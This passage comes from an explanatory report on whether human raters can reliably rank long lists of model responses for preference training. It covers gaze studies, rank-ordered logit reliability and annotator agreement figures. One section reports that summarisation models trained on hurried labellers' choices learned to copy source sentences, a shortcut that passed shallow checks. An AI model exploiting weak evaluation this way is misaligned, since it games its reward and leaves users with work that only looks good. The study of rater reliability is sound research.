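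The share of snacks that people looked at fell by about 1.5 percentage points with each added snack. It fell 41 points from 9 snacks to 36, so even someone who looked at every snack in the small grid would have missed about two-fifths of the large one. People still looked at more snacks in the large grid than in the small one, unless they had skipped nearly half of the small one. They spent only 85 milliseconds more per added snack, or 2.3 seconds more on 36 snacks than on 9.

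Each extra point of liking made a person 2 percentage points more likely to look at a snack and lengthened each look by 11 milliseconds. People also tended to start near the top left and work down, and they looked more often at larger pictures, but neither position nor size had a clear effect on what they chose. About 84% of the time, they picked the best-rated snack among those they had looked at. This figure barely changed with the length of the list, although people looked at a smaller share of the snacks in longer lists.

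However, Thomas and colleagues point out that each snack appeared about 50 times over the experiment, so people could learn to look for their favourites. Someone who knows all 80 snacks loses little by skipping the ones they dislike. A rater sees each response for the first time, so they don't know which ones they can skip.

### Options that nobody looked at

People skipped some snacks, so they were not looking at everything and then taking the best. When they stopped before searching the whole grid, they chose the last snack they looked at only 44% of the time. They would have chosen it every time if they had been stopping at the first snack that was good enough.

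Thomas and colleagues therefore compared subtler models. In probabilistic satisficing, a person becomes more likely to stop searching as time passes and as the best item found so far improves. The chance of stopping at any moment is

q(t) = vt + αC(t)

where t is the time spent, C(t) is the value of the best item seen so far, and v and α are constants fitted to each person. When the search ends, the person chooses among the items they have seen, with better items more likely to win. The formula for this choice has the same form as the first stage of the Plackett-Luce model, except that it leaves out every item the person has not seen.

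That omission matters for training. If a rater looks at only A and B of the four refund answers and picks A, the choice is no evidence about C or D, but the ordinary Plackett-Luce formula treats it as evidence that A beat B, C and D.

The main rival model is gaze-driven accumulation of evidence. Noisy evidence for each item builds up over time, faster for items that compare well with the best of the others, and the person chooses the first item whose evidence reaches a threshold. Evidence for an item the person never looks at stays at zero, so that item cannot be chosen, however good it is.

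Both models fitted better with the effect of gaze on value included. An item of value l that takes up a fraction g of the person's looking time then has an effective value of

g(l + ζ) + (1 − g)γl

where ζ is a bonus for the item while the person looks at it, and γ shrinks its value while they look elsewhere. For nine snacks, the average estimates in the satisficing model were 1.29 for ζ and 0.63 for γ, with liking on a scale from 1 to 7. A snack worth 5 that got 30% of the looking time then has an effective value of 4.09, almost the same as the 4.13 of a snack worth 6 that got 10%. So brief attention can cost a good option its place even when the person has seen it.

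Models of this kind best described between 82% and 94% of people, depending on the length of the list. Probabilistic satisficing explained choices and timing slightly better, while accumulation explained the link between gaze and choice much better. But the experiment does not establish that looking longer at a snack makes people more likely to choose it, since they may also look longer at a snack because they are already inclined to choose it.

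It also does not test the models' assumption that people never choose an item they have not looked at. The researchers excluded any trial in which someone did, along with trials that failed for other reasons. Together these made up about 4 in every 50 trials, so choices of unseen items must have been uncommon.

### Film posters and brain activity

Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing cognitive demand fails to mitigate choice overload*, measured effort as well as gaze. Participants chose a film to watch from 6, 12, 16 or 24 posters while the researchers recorded their eye movements and the electrical activity of their brains. Participants had already rated the posters twice on an 11-point scale, and the researchers had removed films that participants had seen before. They analysed data from 17 people in the first experiment and 28 in the second.

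In the first experiment, some sets contained only posters that the person had rated highly, and others only posters with low ratings. On average, people looked at 69% of the attractive posters and 81% of the unattractive ones. Both shares fell as the sets grew, but the share for attractive posters fell faster. People gain less by searching further when every option is good. The same might apply to raters when a strong model produces nine decent answers, although a rater who has to find subtle errors has more reason to keep reading.

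In the second experiment, people bookmarked films they liked before making their choices. When a set included some of their bookmarks, they chose faster and looked at 69% of the posters instead of 77%, but did not choose any better. Again, they looked at a smaller share of larger sets.

Brain recordings showed that when people looked at posters in larger sets, several of the brain's responses to each look peaked later, and the alpha rhythm at the back of the head weakened more. Seo and colleagues interpret both as signs of greater effort per poster. If they are right, people dealt with long lists by skipping options while working harder on the ones they looked at. In the snack experiment, though, individual looks became slightly shorter as the list grew.

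Choice quality, measured as the gap between the ratings of the chosen poster and the best poster on the screen, also fell with set size. In the first experiment, this gap grew substantially for attractive posters but stayed much the same for unattractive ones. In the second, it grew whether or not people had bookmarks.

Part of this decline may come from the measure. The best of 24 posters usually has a higher rating than the best of six, so someone who picked at random would fall further short of the best poster in a larger set. If the ratings followed a bell curve, this gap would widen by about 0.7 points for the attractive posters and 0.3 for the unattractive ones, whose ratings were closer together. The fall in the share of posters that people looked at does not have this problem, so it is the stronger result.

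People skipped more of the posters in larger sets, but their satisfaction, which choice-overload studies usually measure, did not change significantly in either experiment. Seo and colleagues suspect that people could have searched further but did not think it worth the effort. The prize was only a short video about one of the chosen films. The experiments did not vary the reward for choosing well, so they could not show whether people were unwilling or unable to search further.

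### When ignoring options makes sense

Skipping options can be a good strategy for someone who needs only one. Vidal, Soto-Faraco and colleagues studied this in *Balance between breadth and depth in human many-alternative decisions* (2022), using a game about buying apricots. Players saw 10 or 32 suppliers and got a few coins, each good for one test apricot. After spending all their coins, they learned which apricots were good and then bought 100 more from one of the suppliers they had tested.

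With two or three coins, players tested almost as many suppliers as they had coins. With more coins, they bought several apricots from some suppliers and ignored others, even when they could have tried every supplier once. The number of suppliers they tested grew roughly as the three-quarters power of the number of coins. On the average fits, a player with 32 coins tested about 16 suppliers when most were poor and about 11 when most were good. Players' choices departed somewhat from the optimal strategy, but this reduced their rewards only slightly. *Fluctuations in Sequential Many-Alternative Decisions Reveal Strategies Beyond Immediate Reward Maximisation* (2025) replicated the shift from testing many suppliers to concentrating on a few.

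Shoppers seem to narrow their options even more. *Optimal Allocation of Finite Sampling Capacity in Accumulator Models* (2022) cites earlier research in which people facing many alternatives quickly cut them to between two and five. The worry is that raters may do something similar, reading only two or three of nine answers closely.

But the apricot players were rewarded only for their final purchase. If they had been asked to rank all 32 suppliers, they would have had no evidence about at least half of them. A strategy that works well for a best-of-K choice can therefore produce a poor full ranking, because a rater who uses it to rank every response will fill the lower places largely by guessing.

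### The time it takes to pick and to rank

A full ranking may also discourage that strategy, because the rater has to do something with every item. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, timed online workers on both tasks with lists of two to eight English words. In the picking task, workers chose the most positive word and labelled it as positive or negative. In the ranking task, they put all the words in order and marked where the negative words ended and the positive ones began. For a list of K words, the average times in seconds were close to

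picking: 4.01 + 0.63K

ranking: −0.32 + 4.41K

| Task | K = 4 | K = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one word and label it | 6.5 seconds (1.6 per word) | 9.7 seconds (1.1 per word) |
| Rank and label all the words | 17.3 seconds (4.3 per word) | 39.4 seconds (4.4 per word) |

The figures for nine words are for lists slightly longer than those the researchers timed. Individual times varied widely, and list length explained only 11% of the variation in picking times and 37% in ranking times.

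Each added word took workers seven times as long when they ranked the list as when they picked one word from it. A worker picking the most positive word can stop at "wonderful", but a worker ranking the list has to read both "table" and "branch" to order them sensibly. This is the best reason to doubt that the gaze results apply to rankings, since everyone in those experiments chose a single item.

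But the times do not prove that ranking made people pay more attention. Some of the 4.41 seconds went on moving words around the screen and marking the boundary, and a careless worker can move a word without thinking about it. The picking times do not show neglect either. At 240 words a minute, reading a word takes a quarter of a second, so the 0.63 seconds for each added word was enough to read it twice. The workers were also unusually careful, because the researchers excluded people who failed any of the easy check questions in a task. That left 83 of the 101 participants for picking and 63 for ranking.

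Martín-Urcelay and colleagues then estimated how much a learning program would gain from each second of a worker's time. For picking, the gain per second was highest with three words, because the extra information from longer lists didn't make up for the extra time. For ranking, it kept rising up to ten words, the longest list they considered. The result depends heavily on the timings, and with a different set of assumed times, the best task was to pick from two words. The estimates also use the Plackett-Luce model, which assumes that workers rank the lower places as carefully as the top ones.

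The accuracy results for both words and photographs come entirely from simulated raters. For the words, the researchers drew each word's score at random from a bell curve based on real people's ratings and used those scores to generate the answers. To classify words with 75% accuracy, their program needed 1,310 single labels, 468 picks from four words or 191 rankings of four words.

The advantage of ranking disappears once time is taken into account. At the real workers' average speeds, the labels would take about 95 minutes, the picks 51 and the rankings 55. The simulated raters judged every word equally well at any list length, so the experiment cannot show how much neglect would reduce the value of a ranking.

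### From a glance to several minutes of reading

People can learn something about a picture without looking straight at it. In *Time to Pay Attention?* (2021), people chose between a sure outcome and a gamble, both drawn as pie charts. Where they looked first depended on which chart showed the gamble, even though they couldn't predict its position, so they must have picked up some information from the corner of the eye. People may therefore have partly evaluated a snack without looking at it directly. With text, they can pick up only length and layout this way.

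Text also takes far longer to evaluate. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), 300 people compared pairs of chatbot responses averaging about 136 words each. The text was blurred, and they uncovered it with the mouse as they read. They spent about a third of a second per word, or about a minute and a half per pair. At that pace, nine such responses would take nearly seven minutes, about ten times as long as ranking nine words. Uncovering text this way slows reading, but many chatbot responses are much longer than 136 words.

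Even with only two responses, people did not read everything. They uncovered about 55% of the words for long enough to count as reading, though this understates how much they took in, because readers pass quickly over words such as "the". They skipped more towards the end of a response, and more in the response they rejected (an average of 22 words, against 16 in the one they chose). De Langis and colleagues suggest that people often recognised the weaker answer early and stopped reading it.

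Stopping early didn't obviously make people disagree more. Pairs who agreed on the better response had uncovered 58% of the words, and pairs who disagreed had uncovered 57%. But people can agree and still be wrong, since two people who both stop halfway will both miss an error in the last paragraph.

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern without blurring the text. The study used webcams to track the gaze of 59 online workers as they questioned chatbots and judged the answers, either singly or in pairs. The early part of a response got the most attention, and people moved more slowly through long responses. Some read steadily to the end, while others barely read the response. Skipping may be more common than these results suggest, because the researchers had already removed 24 workers after checking their gaze records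 and conversation summaries. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), a laboratory study of 24 people, also found that people read preferred and non-preferred responses differently.

These reading studies used one or two responses at a time, so they cannot show whether people read a smaller share of the text when given nine responses than when given four. The picture experiments varied the length of the list, but looking at another option took only a fraction of a second. Reading another 400-word answer takes more than a minute and a half at ordinary speed, which gives a rater a much stronger reason to skip it. Having to rank every answer is a reason not to skip any, but a rater can rank an answer after reading only its opening lines.

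## Whether the lower places in a ranking are less reliable

If raters skim the responses near the bottom of a list, the order of those responses should be more random than the order at the top. Economists and marketing researchers have looked for this pattern since the early 1980s in surveys that ask people to rank products or travel options. They found it many times and usually attributed it to the effort of ranking. But later work showed that perfectly consistent people can produce the same pattern when the researcher's formula assumes the wrong kind of randomness. The surveys are therefore weaker evidence for the second step of the argument against long lists than they first appear.

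### The standard check

Researchers can check whether the lower places are less reliable by using the Plackett-Luce model, which economists call the rank-ordered logit. The model treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which people pick the best of all the options, then the best of those left, and so on. Researchers can therefore estimate people's preferences separately from each choice. If people rank the whole list with equal care and the model is right, the estimates should agree apart from sampling error. If people become careless further down the list, their later choices will depend less on the options' features, and the effects estimated from those choices will shrink towards zero.

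To measure the shrinkage, the researcher gives each stage its own scale, σ. For three responses:

P(A, then B, then C) = exp(σ₁r(A)) / [exp(σ₁r(A)) + exp(σ₁r(B)) + exp(σ₁r(C))] × exp(σ₂r(B)) / [exp(σ₂r(B)) + exp(σ₂r(C))]

The researcher fixes σ₁ at 1 and estimates σ₂. If σ₂ is also 1, the formula is ordinary Plackett-Luce. Halving every score has the same effect on choices as doubling the noise, so a falling scale looks like growing noise. The table shows the effect on two responses whose scores are one point apart.

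| Scale at this stage | Noise, compared with the first stage | Chance that the better response wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the same | 73% |
| 0.5 | twice as large | 62% |
| 0.25 | four times as large | 56% |
| 0 | unlimited | 50% |

### What the early surveys found

Chapman and Staelin (1982) reported that their estimates changed with the number of places they used from each ranking. In their view, each further place reduces sampling error by adding another choice to analyse, but the lower choices are more likely to be noisy. They advised researchers to test whether the successive choices give consistent estimates and to keep only the top few places that pass.

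Hausman and Ruud (1987) studied preferences for mobile phones, using eight ranked choices. Their estimates got smaller as they added lower places. They concluded that people rank the top places more carefully, introduced the separate scales, and suggested using only the top few places. They could not give a general rule for how many, because that depended on the product and the length of the list. They also tried a method that does not assume a particular shape of noise. According to *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification* (Yan and Yoo, 2014), that method gave some evidence that the estimates were stable after all.

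Ben-Akiva, Morikawa and Shiroishi (1992) applied similar tests to lists of only four alternatives. They treated a ranking as a sequence of separate choices, in which people might use different rules at different stages. Like Chapman and Staelin, they were influential in arguing that complete rankings should be set aside when they disagree with first choices. If people become unreliable within a list of four, this would affect even the shortest lists that OpenAI used for InstructGPT.

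But the stages of a ranking can give different estimates without the later ones being noisier. In *Logit Models for Sets of Ranked Items*, Allison and Christakis (1994) analysed how 413 physicians ranked eight kinds of life support, from the one they were most likely to withdraw to the least likely. The top and bottom halves of the rankings gave clearly different estimates (p < 0.0001). If the physicians had become careless, the estimates for the eight treatments should have been closer together in the bottom half, but their standard deviation fell only from 0.810 to 0.767, a change Allison and Christakis considered too small to mean much. Described most simply, the difference was that antibiotics moved up relative to the other treatments at the later stages.

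Unlike most raters, the physicians could give several treatments the same rank, and 203 of the 413 did. This survey may therefore understate how much noise a strict ranking would contain.

Allison and Christakis also point out that differences between people can look like differences between stages. Suppose 60 raters want thorough answers and rank three responses A, B, C, while 40 want short ones and rank them C, B, A. No rater puts B first, so it looks like the worst response at the first stage. At the second stage, every rater prefers B to the remaining response, so it looks like the best. The two stages disagree even though each rater is consistent.

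### Consistent people who look careless

Yan and Yoo simulated people who could not get tired. Each person's liking for an option was the sum of a part the researcher could explain and a part the researcher could not, and each person ranked the options strictly by that sum. The rank-ordered logit describes such people correctly only if the unexplained part follows the type 1 extreme value distribution, which has a long tail of high values and a short tail of low ones. Yan and Yoo tried that distribution and four others with the same variance, generating 10,000 samples for each and applying the standard check to all of them.

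These are the average results for 500 people ranking five options:

| Shape of the unexplained part | Scale, second choice | Scale, third choice | Scale, fourth choice | Samples in which the test found inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme value (as the model assumes) | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 5% |
| Normal (bell curve) | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 95% |
| Logistic | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 94% |
| Uniform | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 96% |
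| Mixture of two bell curves | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 100% |

A researcher who saw the second row in real data would probably conclude that people became steadily less sure further down the list. More data would reinforce this mistake. With the bell curve, the test wrongly found inconsistency in 24% of samples of 100 people, 73% of samples of 300 and 95% of samples of 500. Developers who collect many thousands of rankings can therefore expect to fail this test even if their raters are excellent.

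The result also held when Yan and Yoo took preferences from a real survey about electricity suppliers and used them to simulate 1,195 rankings of four suppliers. With bell-shaped noise, the scale fell to 0.75 at the second choice and 0.59 at the third. The distortion was smaller when the features the researcher could see explained more of the ranking.

### Why the formula does this

One of Yan and Yoo's examples is small enough to work through by hand. People rank three options, A, B and C, whose true scores are 2.22, 1.11 and 0, and the unexplained part is uniform, meaning that every value within a fixed range is equally likely. Out of every 96 people, on average:

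- 44 rank them A, B, C
- 20 rank them A, C, B
- 20 rank them B, A, C
- 5 rank them B, C, A
- 5 rank them C, A, B
- 2 rank them C, B, A

A comes first 64 times, B 25 times and C 7 times, so a Plackett-Luce model fitted to these first choices gives the options worths in the ratio 64 to 25 to 7. Under the model, removing A leaves the ratio of B to C unchanged. Among people who put A first, B should therefore beat C in 25 cases out of 32, or 78%, but it does so in 44 out of 64, or 69%. Among people who put B first, the model predicts that A will beat C 90% of the time, but it does so 80% of the time. Making the model fit requires lowering the scale at the second stage to about 0.65, even though nobody made a mistake.

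Most of the gap comes from the lopsided shape of the extreme value curve. Extreme value noise quite often lifts an option unexpectedly into first place but rarely gives one an unusually low value, so the top of the ranking is more disorderly than the bottom. Given that A comes first 67% of the time, the formula predicts that C will come last 76% of the time. Uniform noise disturbs both ends equally, so C comes last only 67% of the time. The bottom is then exactly as reliable as the top, but because the formula predicts that it will be more reliable, the shortfall looks like carelessness by the raters.

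The rest comes from information in the first choice that the formula does not use. Those who put A first do not include the people who liked B most, who would also have been the surest to put B above C. The formula can multiply the stages together as if they were separate because, with extreme value noise, knowing the first choice does not change the odds between the others, but other kinds of noise lack this property.

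Allison and Christakis note that the model is not reversible: fitting it from worst to best gives a different model from fitting it from best to worst. If the 96 rankings are reversed, so that the first "choice" is the worst option, C comes first 64 times, B 25 times and A 7 times. By the same arithmetic, the check now indicates that people placed the worst option carefully and became careless near the top, which is the opposite of what it indicated when the rankings ran from best to worst.

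Fitting the standard formula to whole rankings can still cause errors. In the same example, a model fitted only to first choices correctly gives A, B and C a 67%, 26% and 7% chance of coming first. Fitting the full rankings changes these to 65%, 25% and 10%. Chapman and Staelin's advice to keep only the top places would therefore have helped, even though fatigue did not cause the error.

But ignoring the lower places would not always help. *Semiparametric Estimation of the Random Utility Model with Rank-Ordered Choice Data* (Yan and Yoo, 2017) simulated 500 people ranking five options and estimated how much weight they gave one feature relative to another. When the amount of noise varied from option to option, the rank-ordered logit's estimate was about 15% too low from first choices alone and 49% too low from full rankings. When people differed in how much they cared about one of the features,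 the estimate was 30% too low from first choices and 27% too low from full rankings.

### The same surveys with a different formula

If the logit causes the shrinkage, a model that assumes a different noise distribution should reduce it. Nair, Bhat and colleagues tested this with the rank-ordered probit in *On the Use of Probit Based Models for Ranking Data Analysis*. The probit assumes normally distributed noise and accounts for earlier picks at each later stage. Researchers had seldom used it for rankings, partly because it was hard to compute until fairly recently.

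Nair and colleagues first simulated people ranking eight options. When the noise was normal, uniform or logistic, the logit's estimates shrank as more places were included, and the probit's shrank much less. When the noise followed the extreme value distribution, the logit's estimates stayed stable and the probit's grew. So the probit can also give misleading estimates, but it was more reliable than the logit under three of these four kinds of noise.

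Nair and colleagues then returned to two real surveys. In one, 91 Dutch students ranked six platforms for playing computer games. Under the logit, the scale fell significantly at several places in the ranking. Under the probit, it also fell, with larger drops further down the list, but these drops were smaller than under the logit and could easily be due to chance. They took this as very strong evidence that the logit was at fault. That seems too confident, since 91 students are too few to rule out a moderate decline.

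The other survey had 903 rankings from minibus operators in Hong Kong. Each ranking covered four hypothetical buses that differed in fuel, price, range, seats and other features. The scale fell significantly even under the probit, though by much less than under the logit. Nair and colleagues concluded that the lower places might be somewhat less reliable and that the logit greatly exaggerated the loss. This is the best evidence in these surveys for a real decline, and it comes from a list of only four. But some of the remaining decline might reflect differences between the operators, as with the raters who wanted thorough answers and those who wanted short ones.

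### People who can rank only a few places

A single scale for each stage is an average across raters and may not describe any one of them. Suppose half the raters can order the bottom of a list as accurately as the top, and the other half guess at the bottom. When two responses there are one point apart, the capable raters put the better one higher 73% of the time and the others 50%. The average is about 62%, the same as if every rater had a scale of 0.47.

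Fok, Paap and van Dijk (2012) let people differ in how many places they can rank in *A rank-ordered logit model with unobserved heterogeneity in ranking capabilities*. In their 2007 working paper with the same title, van Dijk, Fok and Paap divide people into hidden groups, each with a different ranking ability. The model estimates who belongs to which group from the rankings.

A simple version works like this. A rater who can place only k of the K responses makes the first k choices as Plackett-Luce describes and puts the rest in random order. If p(k) is the share of raters who can place k responses, then

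P(ranking) = Σ p(k) × (probability of the first k choices) × 1/(K − k)!

A rater who can place only two of nine responses leaves the other seven in random order. All 5,040 possible orders of those seven are equally likely, so the lower places in that rater's rankings do not affect the scores. Another rater's lower places can still count in full.

Fok and colleagues found that treating every ranking as complete can substantially bias the estimates when some people cannot rank all the items. Their model avoided this bias and gave more precise estimates than using first choices alone, as long as some people could rank more than one item. It handles differences in raters' ability better than cutting every ranking off at the same place.

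However, their model is still a logit, so capable people could look incapable if its noise curve is wrong. Differences in taste cause a similar problem. In *Modelling heterogeneity in rank-ordered data*, Vijfwinkel (2017) compared models that let people differ in ranking ability with models that let them differ in preferences. The two types of model gave conflicting results about which difference was present, in both simulated data and a real survey. A developer using such a model to find raters who guess might instead find raters with unusual preferences.

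### The middle and the bottom

The worst response may be easier to place than those in the middle, although everything below the top two or three is treated as one group in the argument against long lists. One reason is that raters can only misplace the worst response by ranking it too high, whereas they can rank a middle response too high or too low.

The best and worst responses also tend to be further from their neighbours in quality. If the quality of nine responses follows a bell curve, the average gap is 0.55 standard deviations between the best and second-best, 0.27 between the fourth and fifth, and 0.55 again between the eighth and ninth. Suppose a rater judges every response with equal care, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. The rater will correctly order a pair with the larger gap about 78% of the time, and a pair with the smaller gap about 65%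 of the time. Disagreement would then peak in the middle of the list even though the rater was equally careful throughout. Some lists will look different, because a strong model might produce eight similar answers and one very bad one, or nine that are about equally good.

Raters also quickly recognise a very bad response, such as the answer about hotels in the refund example, but ordering the others is harder.

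The two surveys that Nair and colleagues reanalysed hint that last place holds real information. Letting the scale fall, which allows for more noise in the lower places, improved the logit's fit to the full rankings in both surveys but worsened its predictions of which option people would put last. That should not have happened if last place were mostly noise. Nair and colleagues regard these comparisons as informal because they fitted the models to whole rankings, not to last places.

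The standard check is badly suited to detecting whether raters can easily identify the worst response. If they could, but struggled with the middle places, the scale should fall in the middle and rise again at the final choice, between the last two responses. But in Yan and Yoo's simulations with bell-shaped noise, the scale kept falling through the final choice, even though no simulated rater struggled at any stage. The same effect could hide a rise in real data.

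### Telling tired raters from a wrong model

The easiest test, which needs no new data, is to fit the model to the same rankings twice, once from best to worst and once from worst to best. If the scale falls by a similar amount in both directions, the noise curve is the likely cause. If it falls only towards the bottom of the ranking, carelessness becomes more plausible, though a lopsided noise curve could also cause this.

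A better test would randomly assign half the raters to start with the best response and work down, and the other half to start with the worst and work up. If raters tire, they should be least reliable at the end they reach last. A wrong formula would give the same result for both groups, as long as the instructions did not change their rankings. Fatigue could also build up from one list to the next, so the researcher should vary the order of the lists in the same way for both groups. *A multinomial and rank-ordered logit model with inter- and intra-individual heteroscedasticity* (Castelein, Fok and Paap, 2020) gives a way to model noise that varies within one person as well as between people.

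Yan and Yoo would prefer not to assume a particular noise curve. Their 2017 method compares every pair of options and requires only that the one with the higher score is more likely to rank higher. If the raters are consistent, estimates from the top places and from the whole list should then agree. But the method tolerates more kinds of noise with complete rankings than with partial ones, so a disagreement could still come from the method. Yan and Yoo say that a clean test would need a method that is equally robust at every depth. Their method could also miss guessing, because it fixes the size of one feature's effect and measures the others against it. If raters became noisier lower down but still cared about the same things, the estimates could stay the same.

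A researcher could avoid the formulas by testing the same two responses, B and C, at both ends of a ranking. One group of raters compares B and C on their own. Suppose 80% prefer B. A second group ranks the pair with seven clearly better responses, so that B and C nearly always take the last two places. A third group ranks the pair with seven clearly worse responses, so that B and C nearly always take the first two. If B beats C 80% of the time at the top and 60% at the bottom, the lower places are less reliable, whatever the distribution of the noise.

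A fourth group could rank B and C alongside just one clearly better response, so they would again finish in the last two places, but in a list of three. If raters still put B above C 80% of the time, a low position alone does not make the order unreliable, and the length of the list must be part of the cause.

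## People ranking the outputs of language systems

The ranking surveys used products, treatments and travel options, which are easier to take in than a page of text. Studies of model-written text seldom record what raters looked at, but they often report agreement, which is how often two raters make the same choice when judging the same responses. Agreement is only an indirect sign of how carefully raters evaluated the responses.

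### Picking one of four and one of two

In their early work on preference training, Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to pick the best of four outputs, either the most cheerful continuation of a story or the best summary of a Reddit post. They had five different labellers answer each question in a 5% subset, and two of the paper's authors answered a sample of 100 of these questions. The two authors agreed with each other 62% of the time on the stories and 61% on the summaries. Pairs of labellers agreed 38% of the time on the stories and 46% on the summaries, and an author and a labeller agreed 44% and 38% of the time. Random picks would agree 25% of the time. (The paper's main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between authors and labellers, but the fuller table in its appendix assigns those figures to pairs of labellers.)

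In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), people compared two summaries of a Reddit post at a time. On summaries from one of the models, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. These figures leave out comparisons in which either person had no preference.

Some of the gap between 77% agreement with two responses and 38% with four would be expected even if people judged four as carefully as two. Two people picking at random from a pair agree half the time, and four responses give people more ways to differ. If one person ranks them A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, C, D, they agree on five of the six pairs but pick different winners.

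Converting one figure into the other takes an assumption. Suppose that on a share κ of the tasks both people recognise the same best response, and that on the rest they agree only as often as chance would have it. With K responses,

agreement = κ + (1 − κ)/K

For the 61% agreement on summaries, κ is (0.61 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.48. If κ is the same when people see only two responses, they should agree on 0.48 + 0.52/2, or 74%, of pairs. The table shows the same conversion for all the figures on Reddit summaries.

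| Who made the choices | Best of four, 2019 | Converted to pairs | Pairs, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 61% | 74% | 73% |
| Two labellers | 46% | 64% | 72% |
| A researcher and a labeller | 38% | 59% | 77% |

On this conversion, researchers agreed as well when picking from four as when picking from two, while hired labellers did much worse with four. This roughly fits the idea that careful people can handle four short summaries and hurried people can't, but Stiennon and colleagues had also changed how they managed their labellers, and better management could explain the whole improvement. They trained labellers in detail, answered their questions in a shared chat room, paid them by the hour regardless of output and dismissed the weakest. In 2019 the labelling company had relied on freelancers and had to return answers very quickly.

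The answer also changes if one of the four summaries is better than the other three, which are equally good, and people choose as the Plackett-Luce model describes. Agreement of 61% then means that each person picks the best summary 77% of the time. On a random pair of the four, they would agree only 67% of the time, because half of the pairs contain two equally good summaries. The researchers of 2019 would then be six points behind those of 2020. The researchers' original figures each have a margin of error of four or five points, which is too wide to rule out a modest loss either way.

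How similar the responses are matters at least as much. Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed with each other on about 80% of the easiest comparisons, between a model's summary and one written by a person, but on only about 65% of the hardest, between two varied samples from the same trained model. When the researchers discussed the comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time. Every pair in a list of nine samples from one model is of the hard kind, so raters would often disagree about the ranking even if they read every word.

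### A shortcut at four responses

Models trained on the 2019 labellers' choices mostly copied their sources, which is one clear sign of thin evaluation. They copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labellers also preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to a human-written summary 97% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. They suspect that some labellers mainly checked whether a summary was copied, because this is quick to do and copied summaries are usually accurate. In a check of 30 Reddit summaries from each model, 26 from the copying model were accurate, compared with 8 from a model trained only on human-written summaries.

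These labellers may have applied the same test to all four responses and learned something true about each. But they left out other aspects of a summary's quality, such as whether it covered the main points. On the summaries, labellers agreed more with each other than with the authors (46% against 38%), as we would expect if they shared a shortcut, but on the stories they agreed more with the authors.

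### Scoring each response before ranking it

Labellers for InstructGPT assessed each response separately before ranking up to nine of them together. On the labelling page that Ouyang and colleagues published, labellers scored each response from 1 to 7 for overall quality and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it followed the instruction, contained violent content or gave harmful advice. They then dragged all the responses into ranked places, and the instructions encouraged ties between responses of similar quality.

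This design removes some of the reasons for neglect. Each response has its own form to fill in, so a labeller cannot skip the ninth. The scores also supply most of the ranking. A response with a score of 2 belongs below one with a score of 5, so the labeller has to compare closely only those responses that share a score. With nine responses and seven possible scores, at least two will always share one. A labeller who can't separate them can honestly record a tie, and OpenAI dropped tied pairs from training. A labeller who has lost interest in the bottom of the list can therefore mark ties there instead of inventing an order.

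But a labeller can fill in the form without reading the responses carefully. The published page shows eight yes-or-no questions, so a list of nine responses requires 72 answers and nine scores. Most of the answers will be "no", and a tired labeller could click through them, much as some survey respondents gave all 13 qualities in a child the same rating. The questions also work better for visible failures than for hidden ones. A labeller can tell at a glance whether an answer about refunds contains sexual content. OpenAI's full set of questions included one on made-up information, but to answer it for the refund example, a labeller would have to look up the regulation.

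The agreement figures are a rough test of whether labellers guessed at the lower ranks. Labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other 73% of the time, and a separate group who had not taken OpenAI's screening test agreed 77% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues set these figures beside the 73% from the summary comparisons, so the figures presumably measure agreement on pairs of responses.

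If two labellers put the same two responses at the top of a list of nine, in the same order, and arranged the other seven at random, they would agree on all 15 pairs that include a top response and, on average, half of the other 21, or 71% overall. Shorter lists leave a smaller share of pairs to chance, and with equal numbers of lists of each length from four to nine, the figure would be 76%. To reach the actual 73% while guessing below the top two, labellers would have had to agree on about 94% of the pairs involving the top two. The researchers who compared summaries came close to that only after discussing them. Pure guessing below second place therefore looks unlikely, at least if ties did not affect the figures much. This calculation does not rule out that labellers ordered the lower places by a shared shortcut, such as length.

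### Thirteen answers in six minutes

*Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) has the longest lists of model responses in these studies. Six crowd workers each ranked 13 answers, all from different models, to each of 50 questions. The researchers picked the six through trial rounds with lists of five short answers, and paid them about $1.05 per list plus bonuses. They told the workers to read every answer thoughtfully and to place a black bar in the ranking above any answers that were irrelevant or unreasonable. Unlike a plain ranking, the bar distinguishes a list of 13 good answers from one in which only the first four are acceptable.

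Workers took 5.8 minutes on average to rank a list, or 27 seconds per answer. At 240 words a minute, a worker could read about 107 words of each answer in that time, leaving no time to read the question or to compare and move the answers. That would be ample if the answers were a sentence or two long, but if they ran to several paragraphs, the workers must have skimmed.

To measure agreement, Koo and colleagues used rank-biased overlap, or RBO, which compares the top of two rankings at every depth. It takes the share of answers that two workers' first places have in common, then their top twos, their top threes and so on, and adds these shares up with weights that shrink at each step:

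RBO = (1 − p) × Σ pᵈ⁻¹ × (number of answers in both top-d lists)/d

The sum runs from d = 1 to 13. With p at about 0.8, the top five places receive roughly 86% of the weight. Koo and colleagues chose this weighting because they assumed workers would put the best answers there.

The six workers' average RBO was 0.54, with pairs ranging from 0.47 to 0.69. The paper calls this a modest but reasonable consensus in its results section. In its discussion of limitations, it calls the agreement fairly subpar and suggests that ranking so many answers may have lowered the quality of the judgements.

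| How two workers' rankings compare | Average RBO |
|---|---|
| Identical | 0.95 |
| Same top five in the same order, other eight at random | 0.90 |
| Same top five in random order, other eight in the same order | 0.62 |
| All 13 at random | 0.31 |

A rank-biased overlap (RBO) of 0.54 is only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Guessing the order of all eight lower places would lower RBO by just 0.05, so it could hardly detect the predicted neglect of those places. Most of the shortfall from perfect agreement must come from disagreement about which answers were best, so even the top places were noisy.

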